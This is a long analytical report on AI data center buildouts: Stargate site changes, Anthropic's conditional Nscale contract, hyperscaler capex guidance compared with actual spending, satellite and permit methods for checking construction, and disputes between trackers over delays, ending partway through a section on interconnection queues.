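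In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more US sites, including one in New Mexico that still needed permits. They counted nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, including a "potential expansion" of 600 megawatts near Abilene, and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. They also expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of the year, ahead of schedule. "Securing" capacity here means reaching agreements for it, which can happen years before a site is running.

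The expansion was among the plans that OpenAI later dropped:

| Site | Announced plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first campus | 1.2 GW | About 1.15 GW by late 2026 |
| Abilene, expansion | A "potential" 600 MW | OpenAI and Oracle dropped it by March 2026, and Microsoft took capacity there |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW at first, with 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 | OpenAI left in April 2026, and Microsoft took over |
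| United Kingdom | Up to 8,000 GPUs at first, perhaps 31,000 later | OpenAI left in April 2026, and Google planned to replace it |

The figure for the first campus is Epoch AI's estimate of 824 megawatts of IT power, converted to facility power. By that figure, Abilene provides about 12% of the promised 10 gigawatts, almost two years into a four-year plan. Large campuses often take that long to build, so the low share doesn't show that Stargate will fail. But most of the capacity still has to come from other sites.

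The companies' explanations differ from their critics'. Bloomberg reported that talks over the Abilene expansion had dragged on because of financing and OpenAI's changing needs. OpenAI said it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere, and Oracle disputed the coverage. OpenAI said the British project was paused and would go ahead when energy costs and regulation allowed. In *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, 李 writes that OpenAI withdrew from both European projects, which Nscale was developing. The original wording was a better guide than either side's explanation. In the British announcement, OpenAI had promised only to "explore" taking the first 8,000 GPUs.

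In all three cases another large company took OpenAI's place, or planned to. OpenAI's departure was therefore better evidence of its own plans than of how much capacity would exist. But replacements can leave too. Microsoft canceled a UK data center project with Nscale in October 2026, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026).

OpenAI's totals for future spending have changed even more than its list of sites. In November 2025 Altman wrote that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030.

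The second total is 57% smaller than the first, but it covers five years instead of eight. Average annual spending falls from $175 billion to about $120 billion, a cut of roughly 30%. Even that may overstate the cut, because spending was supposed to rise over time. A plan to spend $600 billion in the first five years and $800 billion in the next three would fit both totals. Altman had also described the $1.4 trillion as the total cost of owning about 30 gigawatts of computing, which may include costs that OpenAI's partners pay first. OpenAI probably did become more cautious, but we can't tell from the two totals by how much.

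### Anthropic's conditional contract with Nscale

Anthropic's deal with Nscale is stronger than a letter of intent. On August 25, 2026, the companies signed four agreements worth up to about $44.6 billion for computing at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia. According to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026), the amount Nscale collects depends on whether it delivers the capacity and keeps it available. Under one of the agreements, Anthropic owes nothing for a block of capacity until it accepts that block.

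Anthropic can also terminate the agreement if Nscale fails to obtain financing or to start operating on time. Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年* (2026) reports that Nscale disclosed these two grounds in its IPO filing. Both are realistic possibilities. Nscale needs to raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity for the site. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nscale acknowledged in its September prospectus that nobody had yet committed to finance the project.

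So the contract is good evidence that Anthropic wants the computing if Nscale can pay for the building and finish it on time, but much weaker evidence that the campus will be built. A buyer with these exit rights can sign with more suppliers than it needs and drop the late ones, so Anthropic's contracts may add up to more computing than it will ever use. The contract should still help Nscale borrow, but the loans depend on keeping Anthropic as a customer, which Nscale can't do without the loans.

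Nscale had signed only a letter of intent to supply Microsoft with up to 1.35 gigawatts at the same campus, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Yet Microsoft and Google both passed on the deal that Anthropic later signed, as The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) reported.

The sources also give several power figures for the site. Data Centre Review puts the Anthropic contract at about 460 megawatts. Nscale expects to deliver up to 2 gigawatts at the campus by the first half of 2028, and 李 reports a plan for 8 gigawatts in total. A headline that combined "$45 billion" with "8 gigawatts" would pair the price of one contract with a planned campus capacity about 17 times what that contract covers.

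Nscale's prospectus makes the same distinction for the whole company. At the end of August 2026 it had $103.4 billion of customer commitments, but only $2.6 billion, or 2.5%, came from active contracts. *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that in an amended version filed in November, the active part had grown to $6.4 billion out of $105.8 billion, or 6%. Nscale's debt had also risen from $137 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. The debt is an obligation on Nscale itself, so it is stronger evidence of commitment than a larger contract total.

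Comparing the versions also showed that Nscale's funding outlook had worsened. The company had earlier stated that its resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it said it would need more money in the coming year. In early December, Eastmoney reported that Nscale had put off its IPO until 2027, most likely March. Its managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, while investors suggested $16–19 billion.

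CNBC reported in October that Anthropic and Nscale were discussing a second deal at the Monarch site, also worth about $45 billion. If they sign it, the headline total will rise to about $90 billion, even if Nscale still hasn't raised the $30 billion it needs to carry out the first deal.

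## Comparing spending guidance with what was spent

It may be 2028 before anyone knows whether Nscale has built its campus. Hyperscalers' capex guidance is much quicker to check, because a company that forecasts a year's spending in January or February reports what it actually spent about 12 months later. Since 2024, most of these forecasts have been too low.

### Three years of forecasts

The table shows calendar-year figures in billions of dollars. Alphabet is Google's parent company. The spending figures include finance leases and come mainly from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and from later posts by Fitzgerald, who runs the site.

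| Company | Year | Guidance early in the year | Last guidance so far | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2024 | More than in 2023 | About 75 | 84 |
| Amazon | 2025 | About 105 | About 125 | 135 |
| Amazon | 2026 | About 200 | About 220 | 179 by September |
| Alphabet | 2024 | "Notably" more than in 2023 | About 51 | 53 |
| Alphabet | 2025 | About 75 | 91–93 | 92 |
| Alphabet | 2026 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 132 by September |
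| Meta | 2024 | 30–37 | 38–40 | 39 |
| Meta | 2025 | 60–65 | 70–72 | 72 |
| Meta | 2026 | 115–135 | 135–145 | 86 by September |
| Microsoft | 2024 | None for the calendar year | None | 76 |
| Microsoft | 2025 | None for the calendar year | None | 118 |
| Microsoft | 2026 | None until April, then 190 | 170 | 118 by September |

In early 2024, only Meta gave a figure for the whole year's spending. Amazon and Alphabet correctly predicted that they would spend more than in 2023, but that was easy to predict during a boom.

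In February 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the four companies planned to spend more than $300 billion that year. Others estimated about $320 billion by adding $80 billion for Microsoft to the other three companies' forecasts. But Microsoft's $80 billion was for AI data centers in its fiscal year from July 2024 to June 2025. Half of that year had passed when Microsoft announced the figure.

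The four companies spent $416 billion in calendar 2025, or $387 billion without Microsoft's $29 billion in finance leases, so "about $400 billion" is a fair round figure. Some of the gap between $320 billion and $416 billion comes from mixing Microsoft's fiscal and calendar years. The other three companies forecast about $243 billion and spent $298 billion, or 23% more. Amazon exceeded its early guidance by 28% and Alphabet by 22%, while Meta exceeded the middle of its range by 16%.

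Between January and October 2026, the same three companies raised their combined guidance by 11%, from about $505 billion to $560 billion. They may not spend it all. To reach their ranges, Alphabet would need to spend at least $63 billion in the last quarter and Meta at least $49 billion. Their quarterly records, both set in the third quarter, are $51 billion and $35 billion.

Guidance can also be too high. In February 2023 Meta forecast $30–33 billion for the year, and it spent $28 billion. Microsoft's forecasts for a single quarter have missed in both directions:

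| Quarter | Microsoft's guidance | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | About $30 billion | $34.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Over $40 billion | $41 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Over $50 billion | $45.2 billion |

Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported the first result, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reported the last. Microsoft cut its spending forecast in October because outside capacity was late. According to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), that capacity is now due in the first half of 2027, when the company expects its spending to grow faster. If so, Microsoft has postponed much of the missing spending rather than canceled it.

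### Analysts were further off than the companies

According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the consensus (the average of Wall Street analysts' forecasts) at the start of both 2024 and 2025 was that hyperscalers' capex would grow by roughly 20% that year. It grew by more than 50% both times. For the four companies above, 20% growth in 2025 would have brought capex to $301 billion, and they spent 38% more than that.

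Forecasts for 2026 rose even further. In *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, Michael Barton of the investment firm Coatue put the consensus for 2026 at about $518 billion, up 65% from the start of 2025, which implies an earlier forecast of about $314 billion. By December 2025 the consensus was $527 billion. Two months later, Angelo (2026) reported that the four companies' plans came to more than $630 billion, and by October 2026 their guidance was $720–740 billion. Analysts and companies don't always count the same group of hyperscalers, but this can't explain a gap that large.

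Analysts kept expecting growth to slow soon. In December 2025 they forecast that it would fall to 25% a year by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the same pattern in long-range forecasts, with spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth until 2030. Forecasts like these will be too low every year until the boom ends, and may then be too high.

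Analysts have sharply raised their forecasts for 2027 spending, from $82 billion to $301 billion for Alphabet, according to iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*. Goldman Sachs still considers the 2027 consensus "likely too conservative". But analysts can also overestimate spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft spent $5.5 billion less than they expected, and shares in neoclouds fell on the news, according to Scott (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal.

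### Why guidance deserves more belief than a press release

Guidance is legally not much more binding than a press release. The safe harbor for forward-looking statements covers both, and Microsoft begins its earnings calls by disclaiming any duty to update its forecasts.

Spending guidance differs mainly in how soon investors can check it. A hyperscaler reports its spending every quarter, auditors examine the annual accounts, and lying about money already spent is fraud. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) relies on this difference when it uses annual filings to separate companies' real use of AI from hype. A finance chief also faces the same analysts every three months and has to explain any large miss. Hyperscalers are therefore in much the same position as the carmakers whose monthly production plans turned out to be nearly right.

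Companies have also signed contracts for much of what they plan to buy. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of future leases and other obligations. The total is more than five times its capex guidance for 2026, although it includes energy and other things that don't count as capex. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) puts such commitments at more than $3 trillion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

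Hyperscalers can cut back if demand weakens. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capex goes on short-lived equipment, mainly chips. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in July 2026 that Microsoft could slow these purchases and change the timing of much of its construction. So guidance is a good description of what a company intends to spend, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will spend a minimum amount.

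Comparing forecasts with actual spending doesn't show why the forecasts were usually too low. Companies may have been deliberately cautious, because raising a forecast is less embarrassing than cutting one. Demand or component prices may also have been higher than they expected.

### Checking the buyers against NVIDIA's sales

Much of what hyperscalers spend on chips becomes revenue for NVIDIA, which publishes its own accounts. In its fiscal 2026 (February 2025 to January 2026), NVIDIA's data center revenue grew by 68% to $194 billion, while the four hyperscalers' capex grew by 66% in calendar 2025. In the following quarter, its data center revenue was $75.2 billion (Wang and Chen, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, 2026), up 92% from a year earlier. Fitzgerald found that the hyperscalers' capex had risen by 72%.

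The close match in 2025 was partly luck. A year earlier, NVIDIA's data center revenue grew by 142% while hyperscalers' capex grew by only 56% on Vanguard's figures, because hyperscalers were putting a larger share of their spending into AI chips.

A rough calculation also suggests that the amounts are plausible. NVIDIA has often said that large cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue. Half of $194 billion is $97 billion, or 23% of the $416 billion that the four hyperscalers spent. Alphabet puts about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking, so 23% for one supplier's products is believable. A result of 80% would have meant that either the capex figures or the assumption about NVIDIA's customers was wrong.

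This check leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It also can't show whether buyers have switched on their NVIDIA chips, because NVIDIA can record a sale long before a data center opens. The two sets of accounts aren't fully independent, since NVIDIA finances some of its customers.

Government statistics offer a check that depends less on the companies. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualized rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. The paper couldn't determine how much of that investment was for AI, because cloud companies don't report AI separately from other services.

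### What the totals include and leave out

Capital spending can rise because prices rise, not just because a company buys more computing. On its *FY26 Third Quarter Earnings Conference Call*, Microsoft (2026) forecast $190 billion in capital spending for calendar 2026, including about $25 billion for higher component prices. That total would be 61% more than in 2025, but the increase would be 40% without the $25 billion.

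Some of the money also buys things other than AI equipment. About 75% of the largest hyperscalers' 2026 capex is for AI, according to an estimate cited in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026). Of the $135 billion Amazon spent in 2025, $38 billion was outside its cloud division, much of it for warehouses and delivery.

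The way leases are classified can change the total even when a company's plans stay the same. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) lowered its capex forecast from $190 billion to about $175 billion after deciding that its data centers would last 25 years instead of 15. Accountants usually treat a lease as a finance lease, which counts as capex, if it covers most of a building's useful life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life. Many of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be operating leases, which don't count as capex. Microsoft said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged, so about $15 billion of the $20 billion it cut from its forecast between April and October was due to accounting.

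The amounts outside capex are large. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, according to the newsletter techstock01, citing Microsoft's annual filing. Meta owns only 20% of the Hyperion site and will record its rent there as an operating cost. It has also guaranteed the other investors' returns if it doesn't renew the lease. Meta's capex therefore leaves out most of the cost of Hyperion, even though Meta bears much of the risk.

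Companies also rarely give guidance more than a year ahead. In October 2026 the companies gave no figures for 2027, only phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, but that is his own estimate.

### Meta's $600 billion

Meta has also made one much longer-term promise. At a White House dinner in September 2025, President Trump asked Zuckerberg how much Meta would invest in the United States, and Zuckerberg said at least $600 billion through 2028. A microphone later picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted. Meta repeated the pledge in November, and its finance chief said the total included hiring and the cost of running its US business as well as data centers.

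At the time, $600 billion looked too high to be capex alone, because Meta spent $72 billion worldwide in 2025 and four years at that rate would come to $289 billion. The target now looks much more achievable. If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, it would need to average $194 billion a year over the next two years, 39% more than in 2026. Counting wages and other operating costs would make the target easier to reach, and excluding foreign data centers would make it harder.

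Even if Meta keeps the promise, outsiders may not be able to confirm it, because Meta's accounts have no entry for the pledge and the company could choose which costs to count. No hyperscaler has yet completed enough such pledges to show whether they tend to be too high or too low.

### How much to add

Adding about 15% to the guidance a hyperscaler gives in January or February would have produced a better forecast than taking the figure as stated. The adjusted figure would have been nearly right for Meta in 2024 and still too low for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta combined in 2025. For 2026, the same adjustment gives $581 billion for those three companies, compared with their latest guidance of $560 billion.

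By October there is much less reason to adjust companies' guidance upward. In both 2024 and 2025, Alphabet's and Meta's spending was within about 3% of their October guidance. Amazon spent 8–12% more than its October figure, partly because its guidance excludes finance leases.

The extra 15% applies only to dollars. Microsoft's component costs added about 15% to its 2026 forecast, and if prices rise that much, spending 15% more buys no extra computing. The figure also comes from a single boom, so a reader should stop adding it when orders fall or chips sit idle. In 2023, when Meta was cutting back, adding 15% would have produced a forecast of $36 billion, but Meta spent $28 billion.

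## Checking construction with satellite images, permits and filings

Microsoft's accounts show how much it spent last quarter, but not whether a particular building has power. Finding that out requires checking the site itself. Large data centers are hard to hide because they cover a lot of land and need cooling equipment, generators and permits. Free satellite images and online permit databases are often enough to tell whether a campus is close to ready for its promised date.

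### From bare ground to a chip count

Epoch AI publishes its method in enough detail for others to follow. Researchers first have to find the site, since a press release may name only a county. They look for an address in permit documents or scan satellite images for large areas of freshly cleared land. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI found buildings there that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

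The next step is to date the construction work. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images roughly every three days, weather permitting. At 10 meters per pixel, the images are sharp enough to show when crews cleared the ground and when roofs went on. SynMax, which sells satellite tracking of construction, provides a benchmark in *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026). Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead. Many projects due in late 2027 had not done so by June 2026. SynMax suspects that some companies use 2027 as a placeholder because it sounds ambitious and nobody can hold them to it yet.

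Cooling equipment gives the best outside evidence of a building's capacity, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Counting it takes sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, and by industry convention every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts:

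144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The cooling has to remove heat from the computers and some of the other equipment, so its capacity falls between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI usually assumes that a hyperscaler's facility power is 1.2 times its IT power. The Omaha building's IT power should therefore be between 175 megawatts (210.5 ÷ 1.2) and 210.5 megawatts.

Air permits provide a second estimate because they list a site's backup generators and their sizes. A permit for 60 generators of 3 megawatts each suggests a site of up to 180 megawatts. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have far less backup power than their peak demand. Permits can also reveal planned buildings before construction starts, though the developer may change its plans.

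The last step is to convert power into a number of chips. Suppose each chip draws 1,000 watts. Including servers and other IT equipment, using the multipliers given earlier (1.53 × 1.14), each chip needs about 1,740 watts, so 50 megawatts of IT power would run about 28,700 chips. If each chip performs like two H100s, the site has the equivalent of about 57,000 H100s.

The type of chip is usually an educated guess based on what the owner was buying one quarter earlier, and it greatly affects the estimate of a site's computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the whole site has 237 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects about 2,290 per megawatt in 2028, because Google will have newer chips.

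In theory, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right, and in other cases they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. The model was tuned partly on the same data, so it may do worse on new sites. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is therefore usually between 71 and 140.

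Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The building was too small for that to be right. Comparing several kinds of evidence helps. At Abilene, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

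Satellite images, permits and filings are better for checking individual sites than for measuring the world's total AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of that capacity in December 2026, but the true share could be from 30% to 79%.

### What satellite images miss

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how well ordinary satellite photographs work at two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so it isn't a fully independent check on that method.

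The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in October 2024. Khazna said it had broken ground, and a free image from the day before the announcement supports this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", which is a common problem when checking announcements. It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

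The second site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35, so the permits covered fewer than half of them.

Photographs can't show chips, racks or cooling equipment inside a building, or who is renting the computers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A finished building looks much the same from above whether or not its computers are running. Thermal cameras can help, and SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* describes using them on drones to check whether completed sites have power.

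### How many projects are late?

Researchers who track many sites still disagree about how much of the capacity due in 2026 is late. In February, Sightline Climate (2026), an energy research firm, forecast that 30–50% of it would not open by the end of the year. The firm had found about 140 large projects worldwide with 2026 opening dates and a total capacity of at least 16 gigawatts. Only about 5 gigawatts were under construction. The other 11 showed no visible progress, although such sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build.

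*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) bases its forecast range on the previous year, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects pushed back their dates. The range doesn't follow directly from the 11 gigawatts, since the shortfall would be 69% if none of that capacity opened in 2026. Even a 50% shortfall would leave 8 gigawatts of new capacity, which would be a record, since Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 gigawatts opened in 2025.

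In a second estimate, published in April, the Financial Times reported that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 were likely to be more than three months late. The estimate was based on SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* and the satellite data behind it. One example was a ten-building, 1.4-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of building on only one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026).

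OpenAI and Oracle said their sites were on schedule. That is hard to check because, as Latitude Media (2026) noted, Stargate's backers don't publish their timelines. The developer QTS does publish the status of its projects, and about a quarter of its nearly 5-gigawatt pipeline was still under construction after it should have opened. Publishing this information can make a company look less reliable than competitors that disclose less.

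By the summer, many news outlets were reporting that half of US data centers due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced this claim to a Bloomberg article that used Sightline's US figures of about 12 gigawatts planned and 5 under construction. Sightline had counted only nine cancellations.

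Knuhtsen and his co-authors work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival tracker. They argue that Sightline's list includes too many projects that were never likely to open in 2026 and leaves out a lot of real construction. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for sites that North American hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation sites, which other companies develop and rent out.

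The estimates measure different things:

| Tracker | Which projects count | What the tracker compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Sites over 50 MW worldwide, announced since 2024 and due in 2026 | Announced dates with visible progress and the 2025 record | 30–50% of capacity likely to slip |
| SynMax | US projects due in 2026 | Published dates with its own estimates from images | About 40% of projects more than three months late |
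| Knuhtsen and colleagues | North American sites they consider likely to open by the end of 2026 | Their current forecast with their earlier one | Changes of about 1% and under 5% |

Suppose developers in one country announce 12 gigawatts of data centers for 2026. Half of that comes from speculators who never start building, and the other half comes from serious builders who finish 5 gigawatts on time and 1 late. Other companies build another 6 gigawatts without publicity and finish on time. Of the 12 gigawatts announced, 7 (58%) are late or missing, but of the 12 gigawatts actually being built, only 1 (8%) is late. A forecaster who ignored the speculators and expected the one-gigawatt delay from the start would not need to revise the forecast.

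The first method can easily go wrong. For example, the developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2-gigawatt campus in San Marcos, Texas, but planned to have only 50 megawatts running in 2026. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some public trackers listed the full 1.2 gigawatts for that year. If the first phase is late, those trackers will overstate the delayed capacity by a factor of 24.

Counting projects one by one can also mislead, because units on the same campus can run on different schedules. On one campus, SynMax expected the first unit to be six months late and the second to be more than seven months early. SynMax also relies on opening dates from company guidance and an industry database, and these dates can be out of date. A drone flight on July 31 showed that the Helios site was already running, although the database listed November 30 and SynMax had estimated early October. SynMax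 (2026) explained that Helios was a converted Bitcoin mine that already had buildings and power.

SemiAnalysis's forecast already allows for delays, so it can stay stable even when projects run late. Its stability also doesn't prove that it's accurate, and outsiders can't check the private satellite model behind it. All three companies sell their data, so each benefits if customers think public information is unreliable.

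SemiAnalysis's approach is probably better for estimating how much capacity will open in a given year, because it leaves out projects that have barely started. Sightline's figures are more useful for reading a press release from an unfamiliar developer, because that developer may well be a speculator. Latitude Media reports that Sightline found the worst delays among smaller and newer companies.

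### Cancellations by the end of 2026

Cancellations became more common during 2026, but the counts vary as much as those for delays:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Projects delayed or canceled, in research on local opposition | At least 75 |
| Goldman Sachs | January to about October 2026 | Projects canceled or significantly delayed | 86 |
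| Relae | July–September 2026 | US projects canceled after community opposition | 16 |

Fortune (2026) reported the first count, and *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reported the second. It would be strange if 75 projects had run into trouble in three months and only 11 more in the next six or seven, so Goldman Sachs probably left out shorter delays. It linked 76 of its 86 cases directly to local opposition.

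Relae's count is the narrowest, but it allows a fair comparison over time. Cancellations more than doubled, from seven in the same quarter of 2025 to 16. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

Relae estimated that the 16 projects would have cost $64 billion. At $30–60 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for only about 1 to 2 gigawatts of capacity. If the estimate covers land and buildings but not chips, the projects could have totaled more than 5 gigawatts. Canceled projects may also reappear elsewhere, because large developers often hold land in several places and try another county when one turns them down.

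*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reported an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new political risk from the November midterm elections. That is slightly more than all the capacity Sightline was tracking worldwide in February, so Orennia's total must include many projects at a very early stage. Projects at risk may still open on time.

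The cancellations had not yet led to a general slowdown. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported that construction had reached a record by the middle of 2026. Only 1.4% of capacity was vacant in the main US markets tracked by CBRE, a property firm.

### The Nebius site in New Jersey

In March 2025 the developer DataOne set ambitious targets for a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, that it was building for the neocloud Nebius. It planned to deliver 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. DataOne had never built a data center in the United States, but it hoped to save time by using prefabricated parts.

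The building went up very quickly, but the equipment took longer, partly because some suppliers delivered late. In September an executive said that the whole 50-megawatt first building would soon be ready, but satellite images showed that crews were installing only enough chillers for 25 megawatts. On December 15 they were still installing the second batch. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that about 25 megawatts of capacity had power, a quarter of what DataOne had promised for the end of the year.

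They estimate that DataOne finished the first building in January or February 2026, 10 or 11 months after setting its targets. DataOne missed its target by a wide margin, but it still built very fast for the industry, and the delay did not mean the site would fail.

It is less clear when the computers started running. On June 3, 2026, more than seven months after the reported start, SynMax (2026) flew a thermal drone over the site and found no heat on the first building's roof. Another flight on June 25 showed that parts of the cooling system were warm and about 25 of the site's 62 generators were running, according to SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (2026).

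SemiAnalysis and SynMax may both be right about the building. DataOne builds the site, but Nebius installs and runs the servers, so the building may have been ready months before much computing was done there. Chillers on a roof show only that a building can be cooled, so Knuhtsen and his co-authors had better evidence that the cooling was in place than that 25 megawatts were switched on in December.

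Air permits would have been little help here. In August, Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* reported that at least 45 of the generators were running without permits. By late August, Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) listed the site as operational, with 50 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of about 57,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft is probably the user.

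### The Oracle site in New Mexico

STACK Infrastructure is developing one of Stargate's later sites, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. On June 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. But Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029, based on permit applications and pipeline filings.

Oracle originally planned two gas power plants on the site. In New Mexico, as elsewhere in the US, a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year can face a much stricter review. The applications listed each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just below that limit, at 248.9 and 249.97 tons. In December 2025 the state's environment department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 comments, it ordered a public hearing and moved its deadline from April to July 2026.

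One of the applications also showed that the developer hadn't decided which turbines to use. It listed two models, "depending on availability for purchase", at a time when buyers were waiting years for turbines. In April Oracle withdrew both applications and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

Fuel cells still need gas, and the site needs a new pipeline to supply it. The planned pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms a day, equal to about 4.9 gigawatts. If the fuel cells turned half of that energy into electricity, they would produce about 2.4 gigawatts. A pipeline filing can therefore also help an outsider estimate a campus's size.

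The contract required gas delivery by August 15, 2026. In March the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, objected to a fast approval because the state's historic preservation office hadn't signed off. The developers failed to resolve this within 30 days, and on May 15 FERC began a full review, including a study of routes that avoid state land. The pipeline company said in sworn filings that no workable alternative route existed.

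Oracle gave its 2027 date almost four weeks after that review began. It may have an undisclosed backup plan, or it may count the site as delivered before the full power supply is ready. The 2029 date is SemiAnalysis's estimate and doesn't appear in the filings, and FERC could move faster than expected. But the filings are strong evidence that the original gas supply plan had failed. No satellite image would have shown this, because crews could finish every building on time and still have no gas to power them.

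## What happened when requests for power had to be paid for

Most data centers plan to take their power from the grid, and a developer's request to join the interconnection queue is often the first step that outsiders can count. For years, joining cost very little. Then a utility in Ohio and the grid operator in Texas began asking for money and proof from developers who had already filed requests. Many developers therefore had to say how much power they wanted twice, first for free and then at a price, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on unbacked claims about data centers. Neither state kept a free queue for comparison, so the effect of the new requirements can't be cleanly isolated.

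### Why one campus can appear in five queues

In Texas, a developer could once join the queue just by filling in an information form, as Cobler reported in *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (2026). When a request takes only a form, even a company that is certain to build has good reason to file several.

Suppose a company wants one 500-megawatt campus, and getting power on time is worth $200 million to it. Each utility it asks has a 40% chance of delivering on time, regardless of whether the others do.

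| Requests filed | Total in the queues | Chance that at least one succeeds | Value added by the last request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW | 40% | $80 million |
| 2 | 1,000 MW | 64% | $48 million |
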